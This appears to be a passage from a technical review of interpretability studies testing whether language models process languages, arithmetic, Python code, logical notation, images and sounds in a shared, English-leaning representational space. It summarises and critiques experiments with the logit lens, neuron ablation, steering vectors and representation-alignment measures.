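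Switching off the "Russian" neurons in Mistral's middle layers lowered its mathematics score by 12.4 points in English and 10.4 in Russian. Such results show that English and the other languages depend on some of the same neurons in these layers. The researchers interpret the drop in English as a sign that the model relies on English there, but it would also occur if the shared computation were in no language at all. Removing *random* neurons from these layers also lowered the English score by 6.8 points, so much of the damage may have little to do with language.

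This experiment gives only weak evidence for the last stage. Removing the language-specific neurons from all layers ruined the summaries, but removing them from the last three layers lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

The middle stage can also resemble a language other than English. In Chinese Llama, a Llama model trained further on Chinese, the middle-layer readings were mostly Chinese for questions in every non-English language tested.

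### Can editing these neurons improve a language?

If a small set of neurons carries a model's ability in a language, training only those neurons should improve that ability. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tried this on Mistral with 400 documents per language. Average scores on four tasks rose by 2.2 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in Thai, 1.7 in Arabic and 1.8 in Swahili, while training random neurons brought no gain. But English improved most, by 3.5 points, although the training included no English documents, so the "language-specific" neurons can't have been entirely specific to their languages.

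In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether setting the values of language-specific neurons improves zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, where a model does a task in one language after being trained on it only in another. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tested them in languages such as Hindi with the Hindi-specific neurons fixed at a typical, high, low or zero value.

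On XNLI, a test of identifying how two sentences are logically related, the best setting for neurons found by the entropy method raised Llama's score from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. Every setting lowered the Vietnamese score. Fine-tuning the neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as fine-tuning random neurons.

Mondal and colleagues also report that setting the neurons to zero makes the model worse at predicting text but barely affects its task performance. This is true of XNLI but not of their other task, XQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. Zeroing the neurons lowered the share of exactly correct XQuAD answers from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. XQuAD requires the model to write Hindi or Chinese, whereas XNLI only requires it to choose a label, so the models may need these neurons more for producing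 a language than for understanding it.

Even this depends on how one picks the neurons. When Mondal and colleagues selected neurons by how often each was strongly active, they got a largely different set, and zeroing those neurons left the scores at 38% and 55%.

### Removing the language signal

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, removed information about language from the hidden states themselves. They averaged the hidden states for many questions in each language and found the main directions along which these averages differ. If the columns of a matrix $M_s$ are these directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the edited state is

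$$h' = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^{\top} h$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much is removed. They applied this to the middle layers of ten models, including several trained to reason at length, and restored the removed part in higher layers. On mathematics problems in 11 languages, every model's average accuracy rose, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

The gains are small, and they occur in English too, where accuracy rose from 79.2% to 84.8% in the model that gained most. The lack of a drop in accuracy matters more for the three-stage account. If the middle layers needed the part of the hidden state that identifies the question's language, removing it should have made the answers worse.

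In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen-2.5-7B's hidden states, removing this signal moved other languages towards English, while English hardly moved. Even Chinese moved towards English, although it makes up a large part of Qwen's training data. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues removed more of the signal, the model increasingly answered in English. English thus behaves like a default, with other languages represented as departures from it. Unlike the logit lens, the plot doesn't depend on output tokens, so it is separate evidence for anchoring. It doesn't show that the model reasons in English sentences. The model might also answer in English simply because English is the most common language and it has no information about which language is required.

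### Failures at the last stage

If a model solves a task before choosing words in the required language, it could reach the right answer and still fail to express it in that language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li et al., 2025) tests this idea. The researchers had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens on the last ten layers to check whether a correct translation in any language other than the source appeared before the final layer.

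Suppose that the model gets $F$ of $n$ words right at the end and that $A$ words are right in at least one earlier layer. The share of failures attributed to the last stage is

$$\frac{A - F}{n - F}$$

If a model has 280 of 400 words right earlier but only 100 of them right at the end, then 180 of its 300 final errors, or 60%, were right earlier. This share exceeded 50% for 65% of the language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama-3.1, and was especially high for target languages with little training data. For Telugu words, however, Aya-23 often failed to find the meaning in the first place.

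The measure may overstate how often the last stage fails. An earlier layer counts as correct if it produces the right word in any of dozens of languages, and there are nine such layers, while the final layer must produce the right word in one particular language. A fairer comparison would have the model translate the same words into English. If it succeeded in English and failed only in a language such as Marathi, that would be stronger evidence that it represented the meaning but couldn't produce the word.

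Correct answers in the earlier layers were also in English less often than the three-stage account implies. Before the layer where the model switched to the target language, only 30.7% of correct answers were in English in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1. Most of the others were in languages with plenty of training data, and the mix of languages was similar whatever the target language. This is easier to explain if the hidden state represents a concept that lies near words in many languages than if it represents an English word.

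*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between solving a task and answering in the right language. Given English instructions and multiple-choice questions in various languages, Qwen-3-32B chose the right answer 60.5% of the time but wrote in the question's language only 8.35% of the time. The logit lens showed English dominating until about layer 55. In BLOOM-7.1B, English stayed below 10% at every layer.

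They then trained only the last two layers of Qwen. On the same kind of prompt, it used the question's language 99.6% of the time and got 74.4% of the answers right. Training the whole model gave 99.9% and 78.8%. When they trained randomly selected layers instead, the model used the question's language 98.3% of the time but got only 1.7% of the answers right.

Adjusting the last layers is enough to change the output language without damaging the rest of the computation. This doesn't prove that the problem started there, since late layers could correct a preference that arose earlier. Answering in English also may not have been a failure, because the instructions were in English. The training may have taught Qwen which language the researchers expected, rather than given it better control over its output.

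### Sentences that are both Portuguese and Spanish

Martins and Dunn's study challenges the idea that the middle layers discard information about the input language. As described earlier, a preceding Portuguese or Spanish sentence shifted Llama 3.2 1B's hidden states for sentences that are valid in both languages, most strongly in the middle layers. The ambiguous sentences came from news sources, ten for each of seven types of construction, and native speakers of each language checked them. As a control, Martins and Dunn used preceding sentences in French, in which the ambiguous sentences aren't valid.

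The shift may be larger in the middle layers partly because attention has had only one chance to bring in context by the end of the first layer. The preceding sentences also differed in content, so to check that the shifts involved language, Martins and Dunn looked at the 100 of the hidden state's 2,048 entries that best distinguish the three languages. The shifts were concentrated in these entries in several early and middle layers after Portuguese and French sentences, but not after Spanish ones.

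Martins and Dunn explain this by saying that the model already treats the ambiguous sentences as more Spanish than Portuguese, but their distance measurements don't clearly support that explanation. At layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closest to the Portuguese average. At layer 16, 68% were closest to the French average, 32% to the Spanish and none to the Portuguese. Even sentences that followed a Portuguese sentence were nearly all closest to French at that layer. The averages came from parliamentary speeches and the test sentences from news, so the distances may partly reflect the type of text. The study also covers just one small model.

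These results can be consistent with the shortage of language-specific neurons in the middle layers. Information about language that the early layers write can remain in the hidden state without any middle-layer neuron renewing it, and the last layers can then use it to choose the output language. This would also explain why Zhao, Guo and colleagues could remove this information from the middle layers without harming the model's performance in mathematics, as long as they restored it later.

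### What remains of the three stages

The evidence supports the division into stages better than the claim that the middle stage is in English. Early layers bring languages closer together, and the choice of output language depends strongly on late layers. Tezuka and Inoue found that the neurons that move hidden states into the shared space mostly serve several languages, and they describe most of the neurons that move hidden states back out as language-specific.

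In its middle layers, a model relies on computations that languages share, but it also represents which language the input was in. The representations there are often closest to English, though much less so in more multilingual models. Brinkmann and colleagues also found a feature for grammatical gender, which English nouns lack, and this counts against a literal translation into English. The evidence therefore suggests that models work in a shared space that leans towards English, rather than translating each question into English and back.

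## Are arithmetic, code and logical notation handled in the same space as ordinary language?

Chinese and English are both natural languages, so a model could represent their sentences similarly without having a space for meaning in general. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with arithmetic, Python code and a logical notation for sentence meanings. They report signs of a shared space in all three, but the evidence that English anchors it is weaker than for Chinese text. None of these notations is fully separate from English. English text is full of digits, and most programs contain English words as names, keywords and comments.

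### Sums in digits and in words

For arithmetic, Wu and colleagues wrote 846 sums and 277 products in both digits and English words, then compared the hidden states for the two versions. Each expression combined a one- or two-digit number with a single digit.

Models' representations of pairs such as "5+3" and "five plus three" were highly similar. This proves little, because models represent "5" and "five" alike from the start, and the full expressions could be similar only because their parts are. The more interesting finding is that "5+3" was also more similar to "two plus six", which has the same value, than to expressions with other values.

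But expressions with the same value also tend to contain similar numbers. If two of these sums equal 48, their first numbers differ by at most 8, as in "45+3" and "forty-one plus seven". Some same-value pairs contain the same numbers in a different order. A stricter test would compare "45+3" with "forty-four plus four" and "forty-four plus five". Those two resemble "45+3" about equally, but only "forty-four plus four" has the same value.

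To test anchoring, the researchers gave the model prefixes such as "8=5+" and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "3" and "three". These were similar until about layer 25, after which the numeral was more probable. The similar probabilities don't count as anchoring, because with Chinese text the English word had been much more probable than the Chinese one.

Wu and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the hidden states for 100 prefixes. Across the layers, the hidden states passed through the area of the English number words before reaching the numerals. But the map's axes were derived from the output vectors of 20 number tokens, so the map couldn't show anything else in the hidden states.

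### Turning "4=1+3" into "4=1+2+1"

In the intervention, Wu and colleagues tried to make the models write a number that was too small by one, then add 1 to balance the equation. They built the steering vector from English prompts such as "Eight equals to five plus", whose last hidden state represents the upcoming "three". Subtracting a state for "three" from a state for "two" gives a direction for "one less". They added this vector at the plus sign of "4=1+", at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2. At the best steering strength, the models produced the equivalent of "4=1+2+1" in over 90% of the 846 sums.

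This effect is much more precise than the small shifts in sentiment from the Spanish and Chinese experiments. Wu and colleagues take the added "+1" as a sign that the intervention changed the model's reasoning and not just one token. A simpler explanation is that the model added it in response to its own output. Once the model has written "2", the text reads "4=1+2", and "+1" is the obvious way to make the equation true. Giving an unmodified model "4=1+2" would show how often it adds "+1" anyway.

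The layers are also late. By layer 30 of 32, the model is about to produce its output. If the output vectors for number words and digits are arranged in parallel, that arrangement could lower the digit even if the model had done its arithmetic in a separate space.

### Arithmetic without words

Wu and colleagues themselves doubt that number words would be a good medium for calculation, since the Danish word for 92, for example, is built as 2 + (5 − 0.5) × 20. Other researchers have looked directly for the mechanism models use to calculate, and the one they found doesn't seem verbal.

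Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the hidden state at a number $a$ is close to

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry places the numbers along a line, and each cosine–sine pair places them around a circle. Together they form a generalized helix.

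On this account, models add by turning the circles, as one adds hours on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 27 sits at 252 degrees and 15 at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees, or two units, and 27 + 15 = 42 ends in 2. In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for the two numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later ones turn it into an answer.

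To test whether the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and patched in the helix for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Patching in the full hidden state raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by 3.09. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum had a smaller causal effect in Llama than in the other models. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found a circular layout in Gemma 2 2B, for the hundreds digit of three-digit sums.

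Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a less orderly mechanism in Llama-3-8B, where individual neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For "226−68=", one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to other patterns. Their combined contributions favour 158, though no single neuron determines the answer. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such a pattern. They regard circular features as only part of this "bag of heuristics".

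The two accounts differ on whether the model follows an algorithm, but in both it calculates with numerical properties such as size and last digit. Both studies used only digits, so neither rules out a shared space, where "five" and "5" could lead to the same point on the helix. But they offer another explanation for the logit-lens result. The lens can only output tokens, so a non-verbal representation of 3 would appear as some mixture of "3" and "three".

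### Do digits and words use the same neurons?

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared problems such as "44 + 22 =" with versions in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each of 13 models, they estimated how much each neuron at the last position contributed to the model's preference for its answer over the one it gave when plus and minus were swapped. The top 1% of neurons for a format formed its circuit. The table shows the overlap (neurons in both circuits ÷ neurons in either):

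| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
|---|---|---|
| digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the circuits share more neurons than chance would produce. But an overlap of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit are also in the English one. The lower accuracy on problems written in English also makes it unlikely that models convert digits into English words before calculating, since they should then do at least as well when the problem is already in English. The comparison isn't quite fair, because on the English problems the model must also write its answer in words.

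When a model barely used its digit circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. Using the circuit made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. de Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by patching the circuit's neurons. Training data could explain much of the difference between formats, as text seldom spells out three-digit sums. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models calculate better in number scripts and formats common in their training data.

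*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examined problems that a model solved in one format, such as symbols, but not in another, such as text or Python. It copied the values of neurons shared across formats, at the last token, from the successful run into the failed one. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) reports that this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and that the neurons are in late layers. Neurons in late layers may already carry the answer, so the result is clearer evidence that the formats share a way of producing answers than that they share the calculation.

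Some evidence also points to separation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish equations, in digits or in words, from ordinary text in several languages. The classifiers made no errors at any layer after the initial embedding. They could also perfectly distinguish equations in digits from the same equations in words. Like classifiers that recognise languages, these need only one small but consistent component to succeed, and equations have an unusually rigid form. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show that models process arithmetic and language separately.

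*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge, finding across 46 tasks that language and formal reasoning use distinct neurons. Distinct neurons can still read from and write to the same directions in the hidden state, so this finding is compatible with shared representations. But it is evidence against the idea that the same middle-layer computations handle every data type.

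### Lists and function calls in Python

Wu and colleagues couldn't properly test whether code and English with the same meaning have similar hidden states, because exact pairs are hard to find. Functions and their descriptions matched too loosely to produce similar hidden states. The researchers therefore tested only anchoring and causal use, in Llama-2, with the 974 Python programs in the MBPP dataset.

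The first test looked at 6,923 commas inside lists such as "[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]". In the middle layers, the logit lens gave "and" a higher probability than the token that actually came next, although "and" would be an error there. "Or" and "not" scored lower than "and", so the model wasn't favouring English words indiscriminately. But "and" is very common after a comma in English prose. The model may have learned that association from ordinary text and suppressed it only in later layers, without representing the list as something one could continue with "and". Testing commas elsewhere in programs, where "and" makes no sense, would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

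The second test used function argument names. Python's "range" function takes arguments called "start", "end" and "step", but a programmer usually writes only their values. For 540 arguments, the hidden state just before the value was closer to the argument's name in the early and middle layers and closer to the value at the end. Wu and colleagues interpret the name as the argument's role, expressed in English. However, argument names are also part of Python. They appear in documentation and function definitions, sometimes earlier in the same program, and callers can write them out for many functions.

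For the intervention, Wu and colleagues tried to turn 159 calls of the form "range(end)" into the equivalent "range(0, end)". They subtracted the unembedding of "end" from that of "start" and added the result at the opening bracket at layer 17. This worked in up to 67% of cases. The success is hard to attribute to a parallel layout of output vectors, since "start" and "end" don't differ in the way that "0" and a variable name do. But "range(0, end)" is so common that Llama-3 usually writes it without intervention, which is why the experiment used only Llama-2. A random vector might therefore produce it fairly often too, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

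### What programming languages share

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran and colleagues had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate programs between seven programming languages, in all 42 directions. They then classified the tokens decoded with the logit lens as English words or keywords from 22 programming languages.

From about the middle layer, English words and programming keywords became more probable than the correct token, which overtook them in later layers. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range as two dots, the lens showed "range", "until" and "interval". These words belong to English and to languages such as Python and Ruby, but aren't keywords in Java or Rust. English words were the most common overall. Among programming keywords, those of the output language were the most common, followed by those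 of languages such as C++ and C#. The size of the word lists may have contributed to this ranking, since an English dictionary has far more entries than any list of keywords, and the lists for C++ and C# are among the longest.

Using the *MEXA* criterion, Kargaran and colleagues found that C# was the best aligned with the other languages overall and Python was less well aligned. Average scores reached about 0.9 just before the last layer. But the matching programs came from a website that uses the same variable names in every language, so a model could recognise many pairs from the variable names alone.

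Results on individual neurons are better evidence for sharing. In Llama 3.1, the entropy method identified neurons whose removal mainly harmed one programming language, but it largely failed for C# and Java. In CodeLlama, it worked well only for English. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, much as for natural languages. According to an overview in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026), later work also found attention components that convey variable types in three programming languages.

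### Sentences and their logical form

Wu and colleagues' most carefully controlled test for a shared space uses COGS, a dataset of artificial English sentences paired with their meanings in logical notation. The meaning of "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" lists Eleanor as the agent of the selling, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme, or the thing sold.

A sentence was more similar to its own logical form than to others, but the two also share most of their words. The researchers therefore took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in the logical form, so that Evelyn sold the cake to Eleanor instead of the reverse. This changed the meaning but not the words. The correct form was still more similar to the sentence than the swapped one was, even when the researchers shuffled the order of the statements in the correct form. This shows that the similarity reflects who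 did what to whom. The translation experiments included no comparison this close. BLOOM did little better than chance on the swapped names, although it had placed translations closer together than unrelated sentences, so passing the translation test doesn't guarantee that a model represents such relations in a shared form.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the logit lens shows the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme" just before a name with that role. In Llama-3, "agent" almost always had the highest probability, whatever the correct role was, so they subtracted each word's average probability. For example, if "agent" averages 30% and "recipient" 5%, and the readings before a certain recipient are 28% and 9%, then "agent" is 2 points below its average and "recipient" is 4 points above. After this adjustment, the correct word ranked first for all three roles.

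Because of the adjustment, the result shows only that the hidden state contains information about the role and that this information moves the reading towards the right English word, not that the right word is the closest of the three. The researchers didn't find the pattern at all in Llama-2.

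## Do images and sounds enter the same space as text?

Digits, Python code and logical notation reach a language model as text tokens, but photographs and recordings need an added component that converts them into vectors the model can process. Wu and colleagues found that models with such components represent images close to their captions and sounds close to their labels. But some closeness is expected if developers fit the component to a finished text model, because a model that has only learned from text has to be able to use the image vectors.

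### From pixels and sound waves to vectors

In most vision-language models, a separate network called a vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector $v_i$ for each one. An adapter, often just one or a few layers, converts each $v_i$ into a vector of the length that the text model uses. The text model then reads these vectors and the vectors $e_j$ of the ordinary text tokens as one sequence:

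$$\big[\text{proj}(v_1), \ldots, \text{proj}(v_m),\ e_1, \ldots, e_n\big]$$

Here proj is the adapter. *MMNeuron* (2024) describes LLaVA's adapter as a single linear layer and says its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. SALMONN handles sound similarly, with an adapter between its audio encoders and a text model.

Developers train the adapter on captioned images so that the text model gives a high probability to the caption's tokens after processing the image vectors. Some keep the text model fixed during this training, but LLaVA's developers adjusted both the adapter and the text model.

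Chameleon has no such adapter, because its developers trained a single model on images and text from the start. It converts each piece of an image into one of a fixed set of codes, then looks up a vector for that code in a table, as it does for text tokens. The image vectors therefore didn't have to fit into a space the model had already learned from text.

### Captions, colours and animal noises

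Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 images and their captions through LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B. As with translations, they subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs from the similarity of matching pairs. In both models, images were closer to their own captions than to other captions.

They stress that neither model's training explicitly rewards this similarity. For LLaVA that is only partly true, because CLIP's training does reward it, so the similarity could begin in the encoder. This objection doesn't apply to the Chameleon result. But like the translation test, this test is easy to pass. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), which studies separately trained models, gives the harder example of telling "a brown dog chasing a red ball" from "a brown dog chasing a blue ball".

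Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black images, totalling 2,304 patches, and applied the logit lens to each patch. At the best layers, the nearest token in the whole vocabulary was the right colour word for just over 20% of the patches. A random guess among 32,000 tokens would be right 0.003% of the time. However, the prompt asked "What is the color in the image?" before showing the image, so the patches' hidden states could already reflect the word "color". Wu and colleagues used "white", which was wrong for every image, as a baseline, so a general tilt towards colour words is an unlikely explanation.

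In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the question comes after the image, so it can't influence the patches. The readings for patches showing a plate were uninformative in the early layers but still became "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

Wu and colleagues compared each patch of ordinary photographs with the name of the object that filled most of it. In LLaVA, this name had a much higher probability than a random object's name. In Chameleon, it scored higher than the random name at only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In both models, nouns from the matching caption scored higher than nouns from an unrelated one, but this is a coarser test because a caption describes the whole image.

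The sound test used 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking" or "playing cello". In SALMONN's middle layers, clips were closer to their own labels than to other labels, and the logit lens gave the words of the right label a higher probability than those of a random label. SALMONN's input positions don't correspond to identifiable parts of a clip, so there is no equivalent of the patch-by-patch test.

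### Could the adapter produce the sharing?

If the text model stays fixed, training can improve the captions only by mapping image vectors to places where the text model already produces suitable words. The shared space would then result from how the developers built the system, and would be little evidence of whether a model that learns from several kinds of data tends to represent them together.

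Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, examined how much of the mapping from images to language features such an adapter performs. They joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small text model, through a linear adapter, and trained only the adapter. They then applied sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the text model's hidden states. If image patches resemble text at some layer, the autoencoders should reconstruct the patches accurately from a few features, and the descriptions of those features should match the picture.

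These results appeared only around layer 18 of 26. In the early layers, the reconstructions were poor and the features rarely matched the image. The adapter therefore only starts converting patches into words, and the text model's layers complete the conversion, although nobody had trained them on images.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, seem at first to contradict this. Their method compares a patch's hidden state with those of words in nearly three million image captions, taken from several layers of the text model. The nearest neighbours serve as the description. For example, a patch showing a clock tower might be closest to "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers examined, the results were:

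| Method | Compares the patch with | Patches with a fitting description |
|---|---|---|
| LatentLens | words in the context of a caption | 68% |
| embedding lens | input vectors of tokens | 32% |
| logit lens | output vectors of tokens | 24% |

The judge also accepted words for related ideas and for things elsewhere in the image, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the 68% figure alone.

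With LatentLens, most patches were readable even at the input, but the early-layer patches most resembled text from middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. This may explain the apparent conflict with Venhoff and colleagues, who compared each patch with text at the same layer. A patch that already resembles middle-layer text when it enters the model would not match under that comparison until later layers. If so, the adapter maps images directly to representations of meaning, bypassing the stage at which the model assembles tokens into words.

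Krojer and colleagues also tested DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. Its captions scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for encoders trained with text, but most of its patches were still readable. CLIP's training therefore can't fully explain the LLaVA results, although DINOv2's adapter did learn from captions.

These studies show that images can enter a text model's space with little help, but not that a model free to organise images separately would still develop a shared space. Chameleon is a better test of that, but its patch-level results are weak.

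### No word for red but "red"

Wu and colleagues didn't test anchoring for images or sound. Anchoring is a comparison between candidate tokens, such as "write" and 写 after a Chinese prefix. LLaVA can output only text, so it has no image token for red to compare with "red", and the logit lens would show a word whatever the hidden state was like. When "red" is the nearest token in the whole vocabulary, it is nearer than the tokens for red in other languages, but this compares English with those languages, not with images.

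Chameleon could in principle allow a partial test, because its image codes are also tokens. Given a plain red image, one could check whether the representations in the middle layers are closer to the word "red" or to the code for the next red patch. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The lens can also miss what a patch represents. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), late-layer readings of image patches were mostly punctuation and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that text inputs share, the readings for the same patches were "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

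### Swapping colours and animals

Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared space affects Chameleon's answers by giving it images with two plain colours, such as red and green, and trying to make it treat the red part as blue. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the hidden states of the red patches with the unembedding of "blue" minus that of "red". They then asked which two colours the image contained, and counted a success only if the answer named both blue and green. At the best starting layer, the intervention succeeded in over 80% of 48 cases.

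The second colour is a control. If the image were all red, the inserted vector might make the model say "blue" just by raising that word's score, as steering vectors can. In a two-colour image, such a bias would also affect the answer about the green part.

But the model could still copy "blue" from the altered positions, much as it would copy a word from a text prompt. Wu and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that they had in effect given Chameleon half an image and half a text. They reply that the model can't normally process half an image, and that their vector stays the same at every layer, unlike an ordinary token's hidden state. These points make the success more surprising. The experiment shows that Chameleon can use a word's vector in place of a patch's hidden state, but it doesn't show that the red patches originally resembled the word "red".

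The experiment with sounds requires an extra step of reasoning. For each of 1,000 animal recordings, SALMONN had to answer "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, the researchers added the unembedding of another animal's name and subtracted that of the right one. As they strengthened this intervention, "No" became more likely when the change was from a mammal to a non-mammal, and "Yes" became more likely in the opposite case. Simple copying can't explain this, because the answer isn't the inserted word.

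However, general confusion might explain some of this effect, because a vector that merely erased the animal's identity would push both groups towards an even split between "Yes" and "No". Changing one mammal into another would be a useful control, since the answer should then stay the same. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) notes that steering alone doesn't test whether a model relies on shared representations, so its experiments in three models also switch off neurons that respond to the same concept in audio and text.

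### One task in two formats

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, looked at how models represent the task they have to perform. They gave a model five text examples, such as "Gray Wolf : Canis lupus", and saved one hidden state near the end, the *task vector*. They then patched it into a prompt containing only a picture of another animal and checked whether the model gave the Latin name. The table shows average accuracy on six such tasks:

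| Model | Text examples written in the prompt | Task vector from text examples | Image examples, better of prompt and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | not possible |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%, and the models scored at most 1% with no information about the task. A task vector from text is therefore enough to make a model perform the task on an image. It works better than image examples, perhaps because the model has to recognise what is in the images before it can infer the task. The effect also appears in Mantis-Fuyu, which Luo and colleagues describe as trained jointly on images and text.

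They also took task vectors from the text-only models that LLaVA and Idefics2 are based on. These worked slightly better still, with accuracies of 37% and 52%, so the task representations must have existed before the models learned to process images. The hidden states of the images and texts themselves stayed in separate clusters. These models therefore share task representations between images and text, which doesn't require an image of a wolf to have the same representation as the word "wolf".

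Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, found a similar division. They gave three vision-language models the same problems in both image and text form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. They identified the neurons and attention components that mattered most for each version. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of these components.

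Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues swapped components between the picture and list versions of the task. Swapping those that process the question or produce the answer reduced performance only slightly. Swapping those that process the picture or list itself reduced performance to the level seen with random components. This happened even in Gemma-3, which had learned from images throughout its training.

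The hidden states of image patches became more similar to those of the equivalent text, but mostly in late layers, after the model had passed information from the image on to later positions. The researchers therefore copied the patches' late hidden states back into earlier layers and ran the model again. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap between images and text. The same treatment usually helped text prompts less, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain. This suggests that patches normally reach the shared space too late for the model to make full use of it.

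### The platonic representation hypothesis

Vision models and language models may also form similar representations even if they have never been connected. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as models grow, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, which the title likens to Plato's ideal forms. They reason that images and texts are partial views of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations.

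The semantic hub hypothesis is about hidden states within one model, which researchers can compare directly. Two separate models have no common coordinates, so the platonic hypothesis is about whether they arrange items in the same pattern. One test uses 1,024 images with matching texts. For each image, it finds the ten nearest other images in the vision model and the ten texts nearest to the matching text in the language model, then counts how many of those texts match one of the ten images. Unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbors (10/1,023) by chance. A high score would help explain why a simple adapter can connect two models.

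Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how it is measured. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of representations, such as centred kernel alignment, give higher scores to models whose hidden states have more dimensions, even when the data are unrelated. Deeper models also have an advantage because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and the best of them can score high by chance.

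Their correction shuffles the pairing of images and texts many times and finds the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

With $\tau = 0.25$, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. After this correction, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances between items.

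Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that it drops as the collection of items grows. In a small collection, a dog's nearest neighbours may simply be the other dogs, but in a large one, two models agree only if they place the same dogs closest to it. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories almost as well as two models of the same modality, but not on the order within a category. The study also found that the trend towards closer alignment doesn't continue in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it does continue if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers find that agreement between images and text is lower than agreement within one modality.

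Other critics object to the claim about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different modalities align, but argues that this gives no reason to think they converge on an underlying truth. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes instead that models of every modality converge towards the structure of language. This convergence across separately trained models would be a counterpart to anchoring within a single model.

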